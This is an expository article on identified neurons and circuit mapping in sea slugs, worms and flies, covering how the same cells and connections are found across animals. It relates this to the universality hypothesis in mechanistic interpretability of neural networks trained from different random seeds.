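# Identified neurons, shared wiring and the explanation of neural circuits

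## What identified neurons and universality claims are

An identified neuron is a nerve cell that researchers can tell apart from every other nerve cell in the same animal and find again in other animals of the species. Sea slugs, leeches, crustaceans and insects have many, but humans probably have none. Neuroscientists worked out many small neural circuits by recording the same cells in one animal after another and pooling the results. Pooling makes sense only if the cells and their wiring are much the same in each animal.

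A similar problem comes up with artificial neural networks. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of these networks to find out how those parts produce the network's behaviour. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, may perform equally well even though their parts are in a different order and may differ in kind. Some researchers expect the same features and circuits to appear in both anyway. They call this the universality hypothesis.

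### Neurons, synapses and circuits

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other neurons, muscles or glands. Most neurons have a cell body, dendrites (branches that receive signals) and an axon (a fibre that carries signals away). The main signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse. Some neurons fire spikes steadily, some in bursts and some only when another cell drives them. Much of this difference comes from their ion channels, the pores in the membrane through which charged particles flow.

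Neurons meet at synapses. At a chemical synapse, an arriving spike releases a transmitter, such as serotonin or glutamate. The transmitter may excite the receiving cell, making it more likely to fire, or inhibit it, making it less likely to fire. It may also change how the cell responds to its other inputs, an effect called modulation.

A neural circuit is a set of neurons whose connections let them do a particular job together. A circuit explanation shows how a behaviour arises from named parts, their connections and what each contributes. For example, the sea slug *Tritonia* escapes from predatory sea stars by bending its whole body up and down for about a minute. Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues (2022) describe the circuit behind this rhythm in *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*. The circuit has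 three types of neuron: cerebral neuron 2 (C2), the dorsal swim interneurons (DSI) and the ventral swim interneuron (VSI). A brain removed from the slug still produces the swimming rhythm when an experimenter stimulates a nerve, and a model with the neurons' properties and connections bursts in the same pattern. The circuit is a central pattern generator, meaning that it generates a rhythm without rhythmic input.

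### Recognising the same cell in another animal

*Revisiting the Concept of Identifiable Neurons* (Bullock, 2000) sets two conditions for an identifiable neuron. Researchers must be able to name it and distinguish it from all others in the same animal, and they must be able to match it to an individual cell in other specimens of the species. The second condition causes nearly all the difficulty. An anatomist can tell a neuron in a mouse's cortex from its neighbours by its position and pattern of branches, but it has no counterpart in other mice.

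The features researchers use to identify a neuron differ from cell to cell. *Tritonia*'s swim neurons have a characteristic position, anatomy, transmitter and firing pattern during the swim. *A circuit mechanism linking past and future learning through shifts in perception* lists the identifying features of several neurons in the feeding system of the pond snail *Lymnaea*. The large serotonin-releasing CGCs are recognisable by their size, location and steady firing. The neuron CV1a has a typical location and electrical behaviour, and it triggers cycles of the feeding rhythm when an experimenter makes it fire.

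Two other cells on the snail list, B11 and PRN, help to identify each other. Input from PRN is one of the marks of B11, and a direct excitatory connection to B11 is one of the marks of PRN. This works in practice because researchers also use location to identify both cells. But a connection used to identify a cell cannot also be independent evidence that the connection is the same in every animal, since a cell without it might never have been identified as B11. This problem extends beyond these two cells because, by Bullock's account, researchers came to recognise identified neurons by their connections and dynamic properties even more than by position or shape.

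Many neurons have near-duplicates. Researchers group these into cell types, treating the members of a type as interchangeable because they share shape, chemistry, connections or function. The number of types in an animal depends on how strictly one sorts. Bullock wanted to sort on every criterion at once, including where a cell's inputs come from and where its outputs go, and he gave admittedly rough estimates of 3,000 kinds of neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia*, 20,000 in a lobster and two million in a rat. An identified neuron is a type with only one member, or one on each side of the body.

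Such cells are spread unevenly across the animal kingdom. Bullock listed them in land and pond snails, sea slugs, leeches, insects, crustaceans and lampreys. He knew of none in octopuses, squid, spiders or starfish, apart from giant or near-giant neurons in some species.

### The levels at which animals can be alike

Biologists call sameness across individuals stereotypy. It can hold at one level and fail at another. The levels include which cells exist, their shapes, which cells connect to which, how strong the connections are, the electrical properties of the membranes, and how the cells fire. Finding the same cell in another individual therefore does not establish that its connections or firing are also the same.

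A type of neuron can be present on both sides of a brain in different numbers. *Complete Connectomic Reconstruction of Olfactory Projection Neurons in the Fly Brain* compared the two sides of a single fruit fly's brain for 58 types of neuron that carry smell information inward. The number of cells differed in about 17 percent of the types; one type had two cells on the right and four on the left. In two of the types that differed, the total number of output synapses was still almost identical on both sides, so the side with fewer cells made up the difference with more synapses per cell.

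A neuron's shape can also vary with little consequence. The GM neurons of the crab stomach are identified cells whose branching differs widely between animals. According to *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, signals weaken so little as they travel through the branches that these differences hardly affect how the cell works.

The best evidence about connections comes from connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compared two fly connectomes and found that more than half of the connections in one did not recur reliably in the other, though these were mostly weak. Even two cells that always connect may do so with different strength in different animals. Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, studied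 the circuit that controls the heartbeat in six leeches and found activity that was typical of the species but also had features specific to each animal. They attributed these individual features mainly to synaptic strength. Membrane properties vary as well. *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* notes that in the crab circuit that drives the rear part of the stomach, ion currents in the same identified neurons differ substantially between animals, while the relative timing of the cells stays consistent.

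So variable parts can produce uniform activity, and in insects this seems to happen even where the wiring is partly random. The neurons that carry smell information connect to the next layer, the Kenyon cells, in a pattern that appears random and differs between individuals. *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* argues that responses can still be similar across individuals. Conversely, every fly has the same roughly 51 classes of smell-sensing neuron, but their activity differs from fly to fly, and *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* used those differences to predict which odours an individual would prefer.

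All of these comparisons require some way to match cells or cell types. To compare the strength of a synapse in two animals, researchers must first find that synapse in both. Tamvacakis and colleagues call it an irony of the field that researchers can see how individuals differ because the neurons are so consistent.

### Units, weights, training and seeds

An artificial neural network consists of units, usually in layers. A unit is a small calculation. It takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that the units of the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function. A common version is

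$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation and $b$ is an offset. A positive weight plays roughly the part of an excitatory synapse and a negative weight that of an inhibitory one.

Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. The network produces an output for some examples, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network performs its task. People specify how models learn but not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so no engineer decides what a given unit will respond to.

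A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and often the order of the examples. Two training runs that differ only in seed produce the closest artificial counterpart of two animals of one species. Unlike two animals, though, the two networks have exactly the same number of units, connected in the same way and applying the same functions, because the design fixes all of these. They differ only in their weights and in the activity that results from them.

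But no unit in one network has an obvious partner in the other. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that this is because swapping any two units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Unlike a neuron's position in a snail, a unit's position within its layer doesn't help identify it, so researchers must match units by what they respond to and how they connect.

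### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a picture. The activations of a layer with $n$ units are a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and researchers usually model a feature as a direction in that space, which is a weighted combination of the units. Sometimes the combination is a single unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that each responded to curves at one orientation and together covered all orientations. They also found a unit that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explained such mixtures by proposing that a network can store more features than it has units, because a high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions, which interfere little with one another.

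If single units mix features, researchers need another way to get at them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_md_m.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, each $d_j$ is a direction the SAE has learned, and $f_j$ is how much of that direction is present. Training favours a close match to $x$ with nearly all of the $f_j$ at zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each nonzero $f_j$ corresponds to one intelligible feature.

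An SAE has its own random seed, separate from the seed of the network under study. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the method's known failings, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that only some features match one to one between SAEs with different seeds. A mismatch between the SAE features of two networks may therefore come from the networks or from the SAEs.

### The universality claim

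*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks and called all of them speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, where a circuit is a part of the network made up of some features and the weights between them. The third is the universality claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues chose to state the claims strongly even though some might be false, and recalled that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, also made three claims, one of which was badly wrong.

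"Zoom In" presents only "anecdotal" evidence for universality. Curve detectors appeared in several image networks of different designs, as did high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine pattern on one side and coarse pattern on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both are low-level visual features, and the paper leaves open whether they are typical of features in general. Correlated activity would not be enough to show that two models share a feature, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs. The paper proposes a stricter test, which would establish that many models have the same features and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

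"Analogous" is a vague word, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), a study of small networks that learned group operations, split the hypothesis into two versions. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In February 2026, Bali and colleagues described the choice between the two as still unresolved.

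Retraining from a new seed is the least demanding test of the strong claim, because the data, design and task stay the same. If two such runs learn different circuits, strong universality is false as stated, but if they learn the same ones, the claim still has to be tested on other designs and data. The weak claim is harder to refute, because almost any two networks that solve the same problem will share a principle if it is abstract enough. The weak claim is definite only once someone has written the principle down.

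### Assembling, checking and extending an explanation

How far circuit explanations need parts that one can find again may depend on the stage of the work.

One stage in explaining a circuit is assembling its diagram from separate recordings. An electrode study records a few cells at a time, so a researcher may measure the connection from cell A to cell B in one animal and from B to C in another. The combined diagram is sound only if B is the same cell in both animals. Bullock credited the unravelling of circuits to consistent properties that "allow cumulative study of many preparations". A preparation is one animal, or one nervous system removed from an animal, set up for recording. In an artificial network, a researcher with access to the weights can read every weight and activation in a single specimen. It is therefore an open question whether assembling an explanation always requires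 identity across specimens, or only when the instruments record too little of each one.

Checking an explanation might also require finding the same neurons in each animal. Cutting the nerve tract that carries the axons of *Tritonia*'s three types of swim neuron stops about half of the animals from swimming. Tamvacakis and colleagues trace the difference to the strength of inhibition from C2 to VSI, which varies between slugs but does not affect swimming in intact ones. An experimenter who could not find C2 and VSI in each slug could not have explained why only some stopped swimming. The case also counts against Bullock's suggestion to assume, as an approximation, that whatever varies between specimens is less important.

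The remaining question is whether identity is needed to extend an explanation to specimens that nobody has examined. With an identified neuron, researchers can make a prediction about a particular cell in the next animal, which anyone with the right equipment can check. Interpretability researchers are usually less able to do this. *Position* (2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they typically don't know whether the same model trained with another seed would contain it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the field has no settled account of what would make two circuits "the same", and without one it is unclear what to look for in the second model.

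## How identified neurons let researchers draw circuits

Zoologists can find certain neurons in every member of a species, and until the late 1960s they regarded such cells as oddities. By the end of the 1970s they had named them in slugs, snails, leeches, insects and crustaceans, and were using them to draw the circuits that produce particular movements.

### The cells once thought exceptional

Some early examples of identified neurons were very large. Many bony fish have a pair of Mauthner cells in the hindbrain, which set off a startle response. Earthworms, crayfish and shrimp have giant nerve fibres, and a squid has about a dozen in its mantle. Their size made these fibres easy for experimenters to find. Frost and Katz note in *The legacies of A.O. Dennis Willows and Peter A. Getting* that stimulating a single giant fibre in a squid or crayfish could produce fairly complex behaviour.

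Other examples came from counting. In monographs published before 1910, Richard Goldschmidt showed that the roundworm *Ascaris* has 162 neurons in its central nervous system, always in the same positions. In 1932 Alexandrowicz found nine neurons in the ganglion (a cluster of nerve cells) that drives a lobster's heart. In the 1930s and 1940s Wiersma showed that each major leg muscle of a crayfish or crab receives only two to six motor axons. He could tell them apart because some made the muscle contract quickly, some made it contract slowly, and others inhibited it.

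Each case looked like a local specialisation. In *Neural Integration at the Mesoscopic Level*, Bullock recalled with some pain that he and Adrian Horridge had published a two-volume treatise on invertebrate nervous systems in 1965 "without any suggestion that identifiable cells are a common phenomenon".

### The spread of named cells and the use of dyes

Early evidence that the same neuron can be found in different animals came from slugs and snails, whose neurons are often large and lie on the surface of the ganglia. A 1958 study of the sea slug *Aplysia depilans* described several neurons that had the same location, appearance and firing pattern in every animal. Ladislav Tauc studied the largest of them, later named R2, and Eric Kandel travelled to France to work with him. They recorded from R2 and from a giant cell in the land snail *Helix*.

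Three maps of identified neurons appeared in 1967. Dennis Willows located 35 neurons in *Tritonia*, Kandel's group listed 17 single neurons and eight clusters in *Aplysia*, and a third study mapped 21 pairs of neurons in the lobster. Researchers studying crayfish and locusts, who already knew some motor neurons and giant cells, identified ordinary-sized interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons) too. Work on leeches and marine worms followed in the 1970s.

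Outside molluscs, much of this depended on dyes. In *The scope of neuroethology*, Hoyle (1984) wrote that research on the interneurons that drive motor neurons was guesswork before dyes for injection into single cells arrived in 1968, except in a few molluscs with unusually large, pigmented cells. An experimenter records from a neuron through a fine glass electrode, then releases dye from its tip. The dye spreads through the cell's branches, so the experimenter can use a microscope to see the shape of the same neuron whose spikes were recorded. The cell can then be identified by its position, shape and firing.

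Snow used a cobalt stain in this way on C2, one of the swim neurons of *Tritonia*, in *Characterization of the synaptic actions of an interneuron*. Each C2 turned out to send a single unbranched axon to the pedal ganglion on the other side of the brain, where nearly every neuron receives direct input from it. Researchers can also use dye to trace an axon back to its cell body. In 1996 William Frost happened to hit an axon in *Tritonia* that triggered the swim whenever he made it fire. Half an hour later the dye had reached the cell body, which he could then target directly.

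### One full case: the escape swim of Tritonia

The work on *Tritonia* began by accident in 1966, when a trawl near Friday Harbor, Washington, brought up a large pink sea slug. When it died, Willows, then a graduate student of Graham Hoyle, dissected it and noticed orange spheres in its brain, some visible without a microscope. They were the cell bodies of neurons, up to about a millimetre across. He worked out how to record from an intact animal and found that stimulating different neurons produced different movements, including swimming.

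This gave him a map but did not explain the swim, because a neuron that starts a movement may simply switch on other cells that produce the rhythm. The isolated brain generates the rhythm without the body, so the necessary neurons had to be inside it, where electrodes could reach them.

Peter Getting, who joined Willows's laboratory in the early 1970s, then set three conditions for counting a neuron as a member of the pattern generator. It had to fire rhythmic bursts during the swim. It had to synapse directly onto the other members and onto neurons that carry signals out of the pedal ganglia. Finally, the timing of the whole rhythm had to shift when an experimenter raised or lowered the neuron's firing. This last test is the most demanding, because a cell that merely follows the rhythm can burst in time with it. The candidate neuron VSI-A met the first two conditions but failed the third.

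Five neurons on each side of the brain passed: C2, three DSIs, and VSI-B, which most later authors shorten to VSI. The marks that researchers use to find them differ:

| Type | Cells per side | Position of the cell body | Behaviour of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 1 | upper surface of the cerebral ganglion | silent at rest; bursts with the DSIs as the body bends upward |
| DSI | 3 | upper surface of the cerebral ganglion | releases serotonin; fires about once a second at rest; starts each swim cycle |
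| VSI-B | 1 | underside of the pleural ganglion | silent at rest; bursts as the body bends downward; responds to injected current after a delay of up to about two seconds, then speeds up |

Calin-Jageman, Tunstall and colleagues (2007), in *Parameter Space Analysis Suggests Multi-Site Plasticity Contributes to Motor Pattern Initiation*, also used a cell's synaptic interactions to help identify it. This is circular in the same way as with B11 and PRN in the pond snail, but position, colour and firing pattern already narrow down which cell it could be.

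Once researchers had identified the neurons, they tested them in pairs. They put an electrode in each cell, made one fire by injecting current, and recorded the voltage of the other. A response shows only that the first cell influences the second, and it may act through a third. To rule out such indirect effects, Calin-Jageman and colleagues bathed the brain in saline with two and a half times the usual calcium and magnesium. These ions raise the threshold for spikes, so intermediate neurons stay silent and only direct effects remain. Chemical synapses work in one direction, so the experimenter then has to stimulate the second cell and record from the first. VSI-B and the other cells lie on opposite faces of the brain, so the team twisted one half of the brain 180 degrees to reach both.

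Researchers used such recordings to draw a diagram that explains the rhythm step by step. Sensory input excites the DSIs, which excite one another and C2. C2 excites VSI-B, which begins to fire only after a delay. VSI-B inhibits the DSIs and C2, which ends the upward bend and begins the downward one. Without excitation from C2, VSI-B soon falls silent, the DSIs recover and the cycle starts again. None of these neurons bursts rhythmically by itself, so Getting concluded that the rhythm comes from their connections.

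He then checked whether the list of parts was complete by simulating the circuit on a computer. He gave each model neuron the excitability he had measured, copied the time course of each synapse, and set its strength by how much one real cell changed the firing of the other. At first the simulated network oscillated only if he made one inhibitory synapse much stronger than his measurements allowed. He took this as a sign that a neuron was missing, searched for it and found VSI-B. With VSI-B included, the simulation produced a rhythm much like the slug's.

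Getting's simulation was impressive, but it established less than he thought. He probably took his measurements soon after the brains had produced a swim, when serotonin from the DSIs was still altering the other cells, and his saline was too weak to silence all the intermediate neurons. Calin-Jageman and colleagues repeated the measurements in brains that had rested for hours, and the model they built from them did not produce a swim. Sensory input made the DSIs fire briskly and C2 fire a little, but it inhibited VSI-B. The model still failed when they made that input roughly a hundred times stronger or longer, and when they varied each parameter by 15 percent. ModelDB's *Classic model of the Tritonia Swim CPG (Getting, 1989)*, a public reconstruction of the older simulation, now carries a warning that its properties do not match measurements from rested brains.

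Frost and Katz suggest that the missing factor is modulation by serotonin, which would turn a resting network into a swimming one. They may be right, but the simulations are inconclusive. When Calin-Jageman and colleagues added the known effects of serotonin, even in exaggerated form, the model still failed. They then tried nearly two million combinations of settings between their own values and Getting's. The results suggested that several connections must change together, above all so that VSI-B can fire and the DSIs can drive C2 more strongly. Getting had shown that neurons of these three types can generate the rhythm if their connections have suitable strengths, but how a resting brain reaches those strengths is still partly unexplained.

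The correction depended on identified neurons. Calin-Jageman and colleagues compared their measurements of each connection with Getting's and found that the two sets agreed for the connections between the DSIs and VSI-B but differed for the other four. If they had not known that both laboratories had recorded from the same cells, they could have attributed any disagreement to a different choice of neurons.

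### Circuits from other animals

Kandel's 1967 map of neurons in *Aplysia*, the other celebrated slug, included 17 that he could identify individually and eight clusters whose members he could not. Bullock reported that even experts who expected most neurons in these animals to prove identifiable made an exception for one cluster, the bag cells. Kandel and others nevertheless used the giant cells of the abdominal ganglion to study the movements that the ganglion controls and to describe cellular events in simple forms of learning.

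Hoyle admired the depth of this research but doubted its value for understanding behaviour. He thought *Aplysia* was popular solely because its cells were large, coloured and accessible, and that the reflexes under study were too simple to reveal how animals produce complex behaviour. His complaint is partly one of taste (he called the animal a "behaviorally boring glob of squishy protoplasm"), but it also raises a serious concern that researchers may choose questions because they can be studied in easily found cells.

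Hoyle preferred the grasshopper's jump. By 1984 the diagram of its circuit included a leg-extending motor neuron that he had described in 1953, visual interneurons from papers of 1971 and 1974, an interneuron described in 1976 that responds to sound and vibration, and two more interneurons from 1980 and 1981. Several laboratories had contributed over almost three decades, and they could build on one another's work because a name such as DCMD, for one of the visual neurons, referred to the same cell in every grasshopper. Hoyle acknowledged that some neurons might still be missing, but he expected them to play only minor roles.

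*Neuronal control of swimming* describes another circuit, in which the interneurons that generate the leech's swimming rhythm drive its motor neurons. These interneurons excite both the motor neurons that excite muscles and the ones that inhibit muscles, but they inhibit only the inhibitory ones. The study found only one case of a motor neuron connecting back to the rhythm-generating interneurons. Identification matters even more for showing that a connection is absent than for showing that it is present, because an experimenter who finds no connection must be sure of having tested the right two cells.

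### The arithmetic of pooling

A small calculation shows why researchers needed to find the same cells again. Suppose a circuit has nine neurons, as the lobster's heart ganglion does. The number of pairs to test is

$$\frac{9 \times 8}{2} = 36.$$

An experimenter with three electrodes can record from three cells at a time and so test three pairs in each preparation. Nine cells form 36 pairs, so testing them all takes at least 12 preparations. Twelve are enough if the experimenter arranges the names of the cells in a three-by-three square and uses a separate preparation for each of the three rows, three columns and six diagonals, including diagonals that wrap round the edges. Every pair is then tested exactly once.

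Under this plan, the experimenter has to find each neuron in four different animals. If the cell called number 5 is the same in all four, the 12 sets of results fit together into one diagram. Otherwise, they are 12 separate fragments of three cells each, and more recordings of this kind can't join them.

Mistakes in naming do more damage than one might expect, because a pair has the right label only if both of its cells do. If the experimenter names each cell correctly 90 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the expected number of correctly labelled pairs is

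$$36 \times 0.9^2 \approx 29.$$

About seven pairs are mislabelled. Some of these errors will be harmless, such as those where neither the intended pair nor the actual one has a connection, but the experimenter can't tell which ones from the recordings. To expect fewer than one mislabelled pair in the whole diagram, the experimenter would have to name cells correctly more than 98.6 percent of the time.

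Repetition helps only with random labelling errors. If the experimenter tests each pair in three preparations and accepts the majority result, about 33 pairs will have been labelled correctly in at least two of the three. This requires 36 preparations. But an experimenter who always mistakes one neuron for its neighbour will get consistent results and draw the wrong diagram, because every repetition contains the same error.

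With nine electrodes, an experimenter could test all 36 pairs in one preparation and draw that animal's circuit without finding any of its cells in another animal. Researchers need identified neurons to draw the diagram because an electrode study can record only a few cells at once.

Researchers pool measurements of neurons and synapses as well as the presence or absence of connections. To build their model neurons, Calin-Jageman and colleagues measured seven C2s, five DSIs and three VSI-Bs, each in a different preparation. They averaged the values for the C2s and the DSIs, but took those for VSI-B from the single cell with the lowest resting voltage, because one of its ion currents depends strongly on voltage. For each connection, they used the median strength from several preparations. The resulting model is a composite that matches no single slug, and the medians leave out differences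 between slugs, such as those in the C2-to-VSI synapse, which determine whether a slug can still swim after a lesion.

### What Bullock and Hoyle claimed for identified neurons

Bullock considered the recognition of identified neurons one of the major revolutions in neuroscience. He wrote that because researchers recognised the cells chiefly by their connections, the discovery brought "the powerful and exhilarating idea that circuitry can be worked out". He was surprised that working out circuits proved possible.

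Hoyle went further, arguing that the only way to understand a behaviour fully is through the individual neurons that produce it and the circuits in which they operate. He saw no barrier to obtaining all the necessary knowledge for some invertebrates. But he thought researchers might never fully understand anything beyond the simplest movements in vertebrates, because vertebrates have too many neurons and experimenters cannot reach them.

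Hoyle's colleagues replied that where an invertebrate uses one neuron, a vertebrate uses a mass of roughly equivalent ones, so what researchers learn about one member should hold for the rest. Hoyle answered that nobody had demonstrated this for any group of neurons during behaviour. The point is central to the disagreement because if the members of a group are interchangeable, researchers can pool results across the group and don't need to find one particular cell again. The 2007 model of the *Tritonia* circuit already relies on this to a small extent. The circuit has three DSIs on each side, and the model represents all six with one typical DSI whose synapses are six times as strong. It was enough that researchers could recognise the type reliably, even though its members were not unique.

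Bullock came to think that the programme had gone too far. In his view, euphoria over a "bizarre feature of some hairless invertebrates" had become orthodoxy, and he sometimes had the impression that "circuit chasing" was all that mattered in the study of how nervous systems work. By that standard, vertebrate researchers could not hope to understand their animals.

He also objected on scientific grounds that a diagram of cells and synapses leaves out much of what neurons do, including graded signals without spikes, the slow effects of modulators and the influence of electrical fields on neighbouring cells. He cited Selverston's frustration that researchers seemed to know the lobster's stomach ganglion almost completely, with its 30 neurons and their connections, but still could not explain its behaviour. He did not think that identified cells must form separate circuits for separate behaviours,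 since much of the evidence pointed to groups with "fuzzy membership". *Tritonia* supports this view. The animal rarely swims, and the rest of the time its swim neurons take part in crawling and reflex withdrawals.

### Large cells and reliable behaviours

These researchers also chose animals whose neurons were easy to record from as well as identify. Tamvacakis and colleagues point out that gastropod neurons survive repeated punctures, so an experimenter can record from one for hours or return to it over several days. Mouse neurons would be much harder to work with, even if they could be individually identified.

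Researchers also chose convenient behaviours. According to Tamvacakis and colleagues, an early strategy was to study behaviours that varied little or not at all, such as rhythmic movements. *Tritonia*, for example, swims whenever something provokes it strongly enough. Hoyle thought students of animal instinct had succeeded because they confined themselves to stereotyped acts, and he wanted physiologists to do the same.

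Work on a related sea slug, *Pleurobranchaea*, suggests how much a reliable behaviour helped. It has identifiable counterparts of C2 and the DSIs, but fewer than 30 percent of the animals swim in response to a strong stimulus on any given day, and the same animal may swim on one day and not on another. Even with identifiable neurons, researchers had to follow individual animals over time to learn that most of this variation was within individuals rather than between them.

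The small number of neurons may have mattered as much as their identity. In the slug *Tritonia*, researchers could record from every known neuron in the circuit and disturb each in turn, which let them establish that the rhythm comes from connections rather than from cells that burst by themselves. Getting spent his last working years on the breathing rhythm of guinea pigs, which involves far more neurons. Frost and Katz report that researchers still disagree about whether the mammalian breathing rhythm depends on cells that burst by themselves. Comparing the two animals can't show which difference made the slug's rhythm easier to explain, because the guinea pig's neurons are smaller and more numerous, and they aren't individually identified.

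## How alike the wiring is from animal to animal

Researchers who pool recordings from many animals assume that the animals are wired alike. Testing this requires a full diagram of the same circuit from each of several animals. To make each diagram, researchers preserve the tissue, usually cut it into slices 30 to 50 nanometres thick, photograph every slice with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one picture to the next. Synapses appear as dark patches on the membrane with small sacs of transmitter nearby.

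These comparisons mostly support the assumption for connections with many synapses. Connections with only one or two synapses often appear in one animal but not in another, although mistakes in the maps explain some of this difference.

### Matching cells and counting connections

Comparing wiring between animals starts with finding the same cells in each. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) identified those in its brain by the position of the cell body, the route of the fibres and the cell's shape. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, too many to match by eye. For *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, researchers used software to align two brains and score each pair of neurons for similarity in shape, then checked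 the best candidates themselves.

Neurons with similar shapes can have different partners, so the fly researchers also used connections to match neurons in hard cases. This is circular, as it was with B11 and PRN in the pond snail, and can make the wiring look more alike than it is. The researchers limited the problem by making the clear matches from shape alone before comparing partners.

The next step is to decide what counts as a connection. Witvliet and colleagues counted a connection wherever one cell made at least one chemical synapse onto another. Fly researchers often count between cell types instead. They call all the synapses from one type to another an edge, and the number of synapses its weight. If two cells of type A each make five synapses onto a cell of type B, the edge from A to B has a weight of ten. It would still have a weight of ten in a fly where one of the A cells made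 all ten synapses, so this way of counting hides some differences between individual cells.

Researchers must also allow for errors in the maps. Xu, Jarrell and colleagues (2013), in *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, found some ambiguities in the worm images that nobody can resolve. Fly maps are far less complete. The hemibrain covers about half of one female fly's central brain. Schlegel, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome*, reported that it captures about 39 percent of a neuron's synaptic connections on average. Many of the other synapses are on thin twigs that nobody has managed to attach to a neuron.

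Missing synapses can make identical brains look different. Suppose two brains have exactly the same wiring, and each map captures 40 percent of the synapses at random. The chance that a map shows an edge of $n$ synapses is

$$1 - 0.6^n.$$

This is 40 percent for an edge with one synapse and over 99 percent for an edge with ten. Weak edges would seem to vary between the two brains and strong ones would seem constant, even though the wiring was identical. Real losses are less random, since one missing branch can remove many synapses at once, but weak edges can still fail to recur without any difference between the animals.

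### Eight genetically identical worms

Sydney Brenner and colleagues took up *C. elegans* in the 1960s partly because they hoped to map its whole nervous system. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* explains that the worm, about a millimetre long and 70 micrometres wide, was small enough to give them a reasonable chance of mapping it by hand. The map appeared in 1986, after more than a decade of work.

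According to *Toward a more accurate 3D atlas of C. elegans neurons*, the mapmakers built the worm's wiring map by joining overlapping sections from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, one late larva and one adult male. Like the pooled circuit diagrams of sea slugs, the map gave a general picture of the species but could not show how individuals differ.

Witvliet and colleagues reconstructed the brains of eight hermaphrodite worms separately. The worms were genetically identical and grew up in the same conditions, but their ages ranged from newly hatched to young adult. Three people marked the chemical synapses independently, and the team kept only the synapses that at least two of them found. In several worms a fibre stopped short or took the wrong route around the brain, but the team could still identify every cell.

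The connections were less uniform than the cells. The team called a connection stable if it appeared in at least seven of the eight worms and kept roughly the same relative strength. Stable connections made up about 43 percent of those in the adult brain and held about 72 percent of the synapses. Another 14 percent of connections grew or shrank consistently with age. The remaining 43 percent were variable, but they held only 16 percent of the synapses. In adults a stable connection had 6.6 synapses on average and a variable one had 1.4.

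Stable and variable connections overlap in number of synapses, so any cut-off that removed variable connections also removed some stable ones. Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least, and those from modulatory neurons varied most. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that modulatory neurons depend less on precisely placed synapses because they release their chemicals over a wider area.

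The 43 percent figure for variable connections depends partly on a strict definition, since a connection present in six of the eight worms could count as variable. The worms also differed in age, and only two were adults. To check whether variability was confined to development, the team compared these two with an adult from the 1986 project and found that about half of the connections still varied.

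Some of that variation may come from differences in how people read the images. Witvliet and colleagues found that a 2019 re-annotation of the same 1986 worm included only one of more than 50 synapses onto one muscle. If the two annotations had come from different worms, this could have looked like a striking individual difference.

Any real variation must come from chance events in development or from experience, not from genetic differences. In this respect the eight worms resemble neural networks trained from different random seeds, although no experimenter controlled the worms' random events.

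### A larval eye circuit mapped twice

Mapping a second animal can also correct the first map. Randel, Shahidi and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome*, compared the eye circuits of two three-day-old marine worm larvae from the same batch. The circuit in the second larva had 106 neurons, along with the muscles and the beating, hair-covered cells it controls.

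The team could match some neurons one to one and others only as groups. They averaged the connections within each group, then ranked the connections in each larva from weakest to strongest. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. All the major connections appeared in both larvae. Randel and colleagues call the circuit strongly stereotyped, which is fair for its main pathways, but this correlation could still allow many smaller differences. Most neuron types had significantly similar partners in the two larvae. The exceptions had very few synapses in the circuit or were cut off at the edge of the first map.

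MNr3, on the right side, is the only motor neuron in the circuit that connects to motor neurons on the opposite side of the body. The same asymmetry appears in both larvae, so it is much less likely to be an accident of development or a tracing mistake than if it had been found in only one.

The second map also changed the classification of several cells. In the first larva, the team had classed 11 cells as motor neurons, although five of them made no synapses onto muscles or beating cells. The team had assumed that those five made such synapses in the trunk, which the first map did not cover. The second map covered the whole body and showed that the five were more likely to be interneurons.

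### Which connections recur in fruit flies

The largest comparisons use fruit flies. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compares three hemispheres from two females, one from the hemibrain and two from FlyWire, a map of an entire brain.

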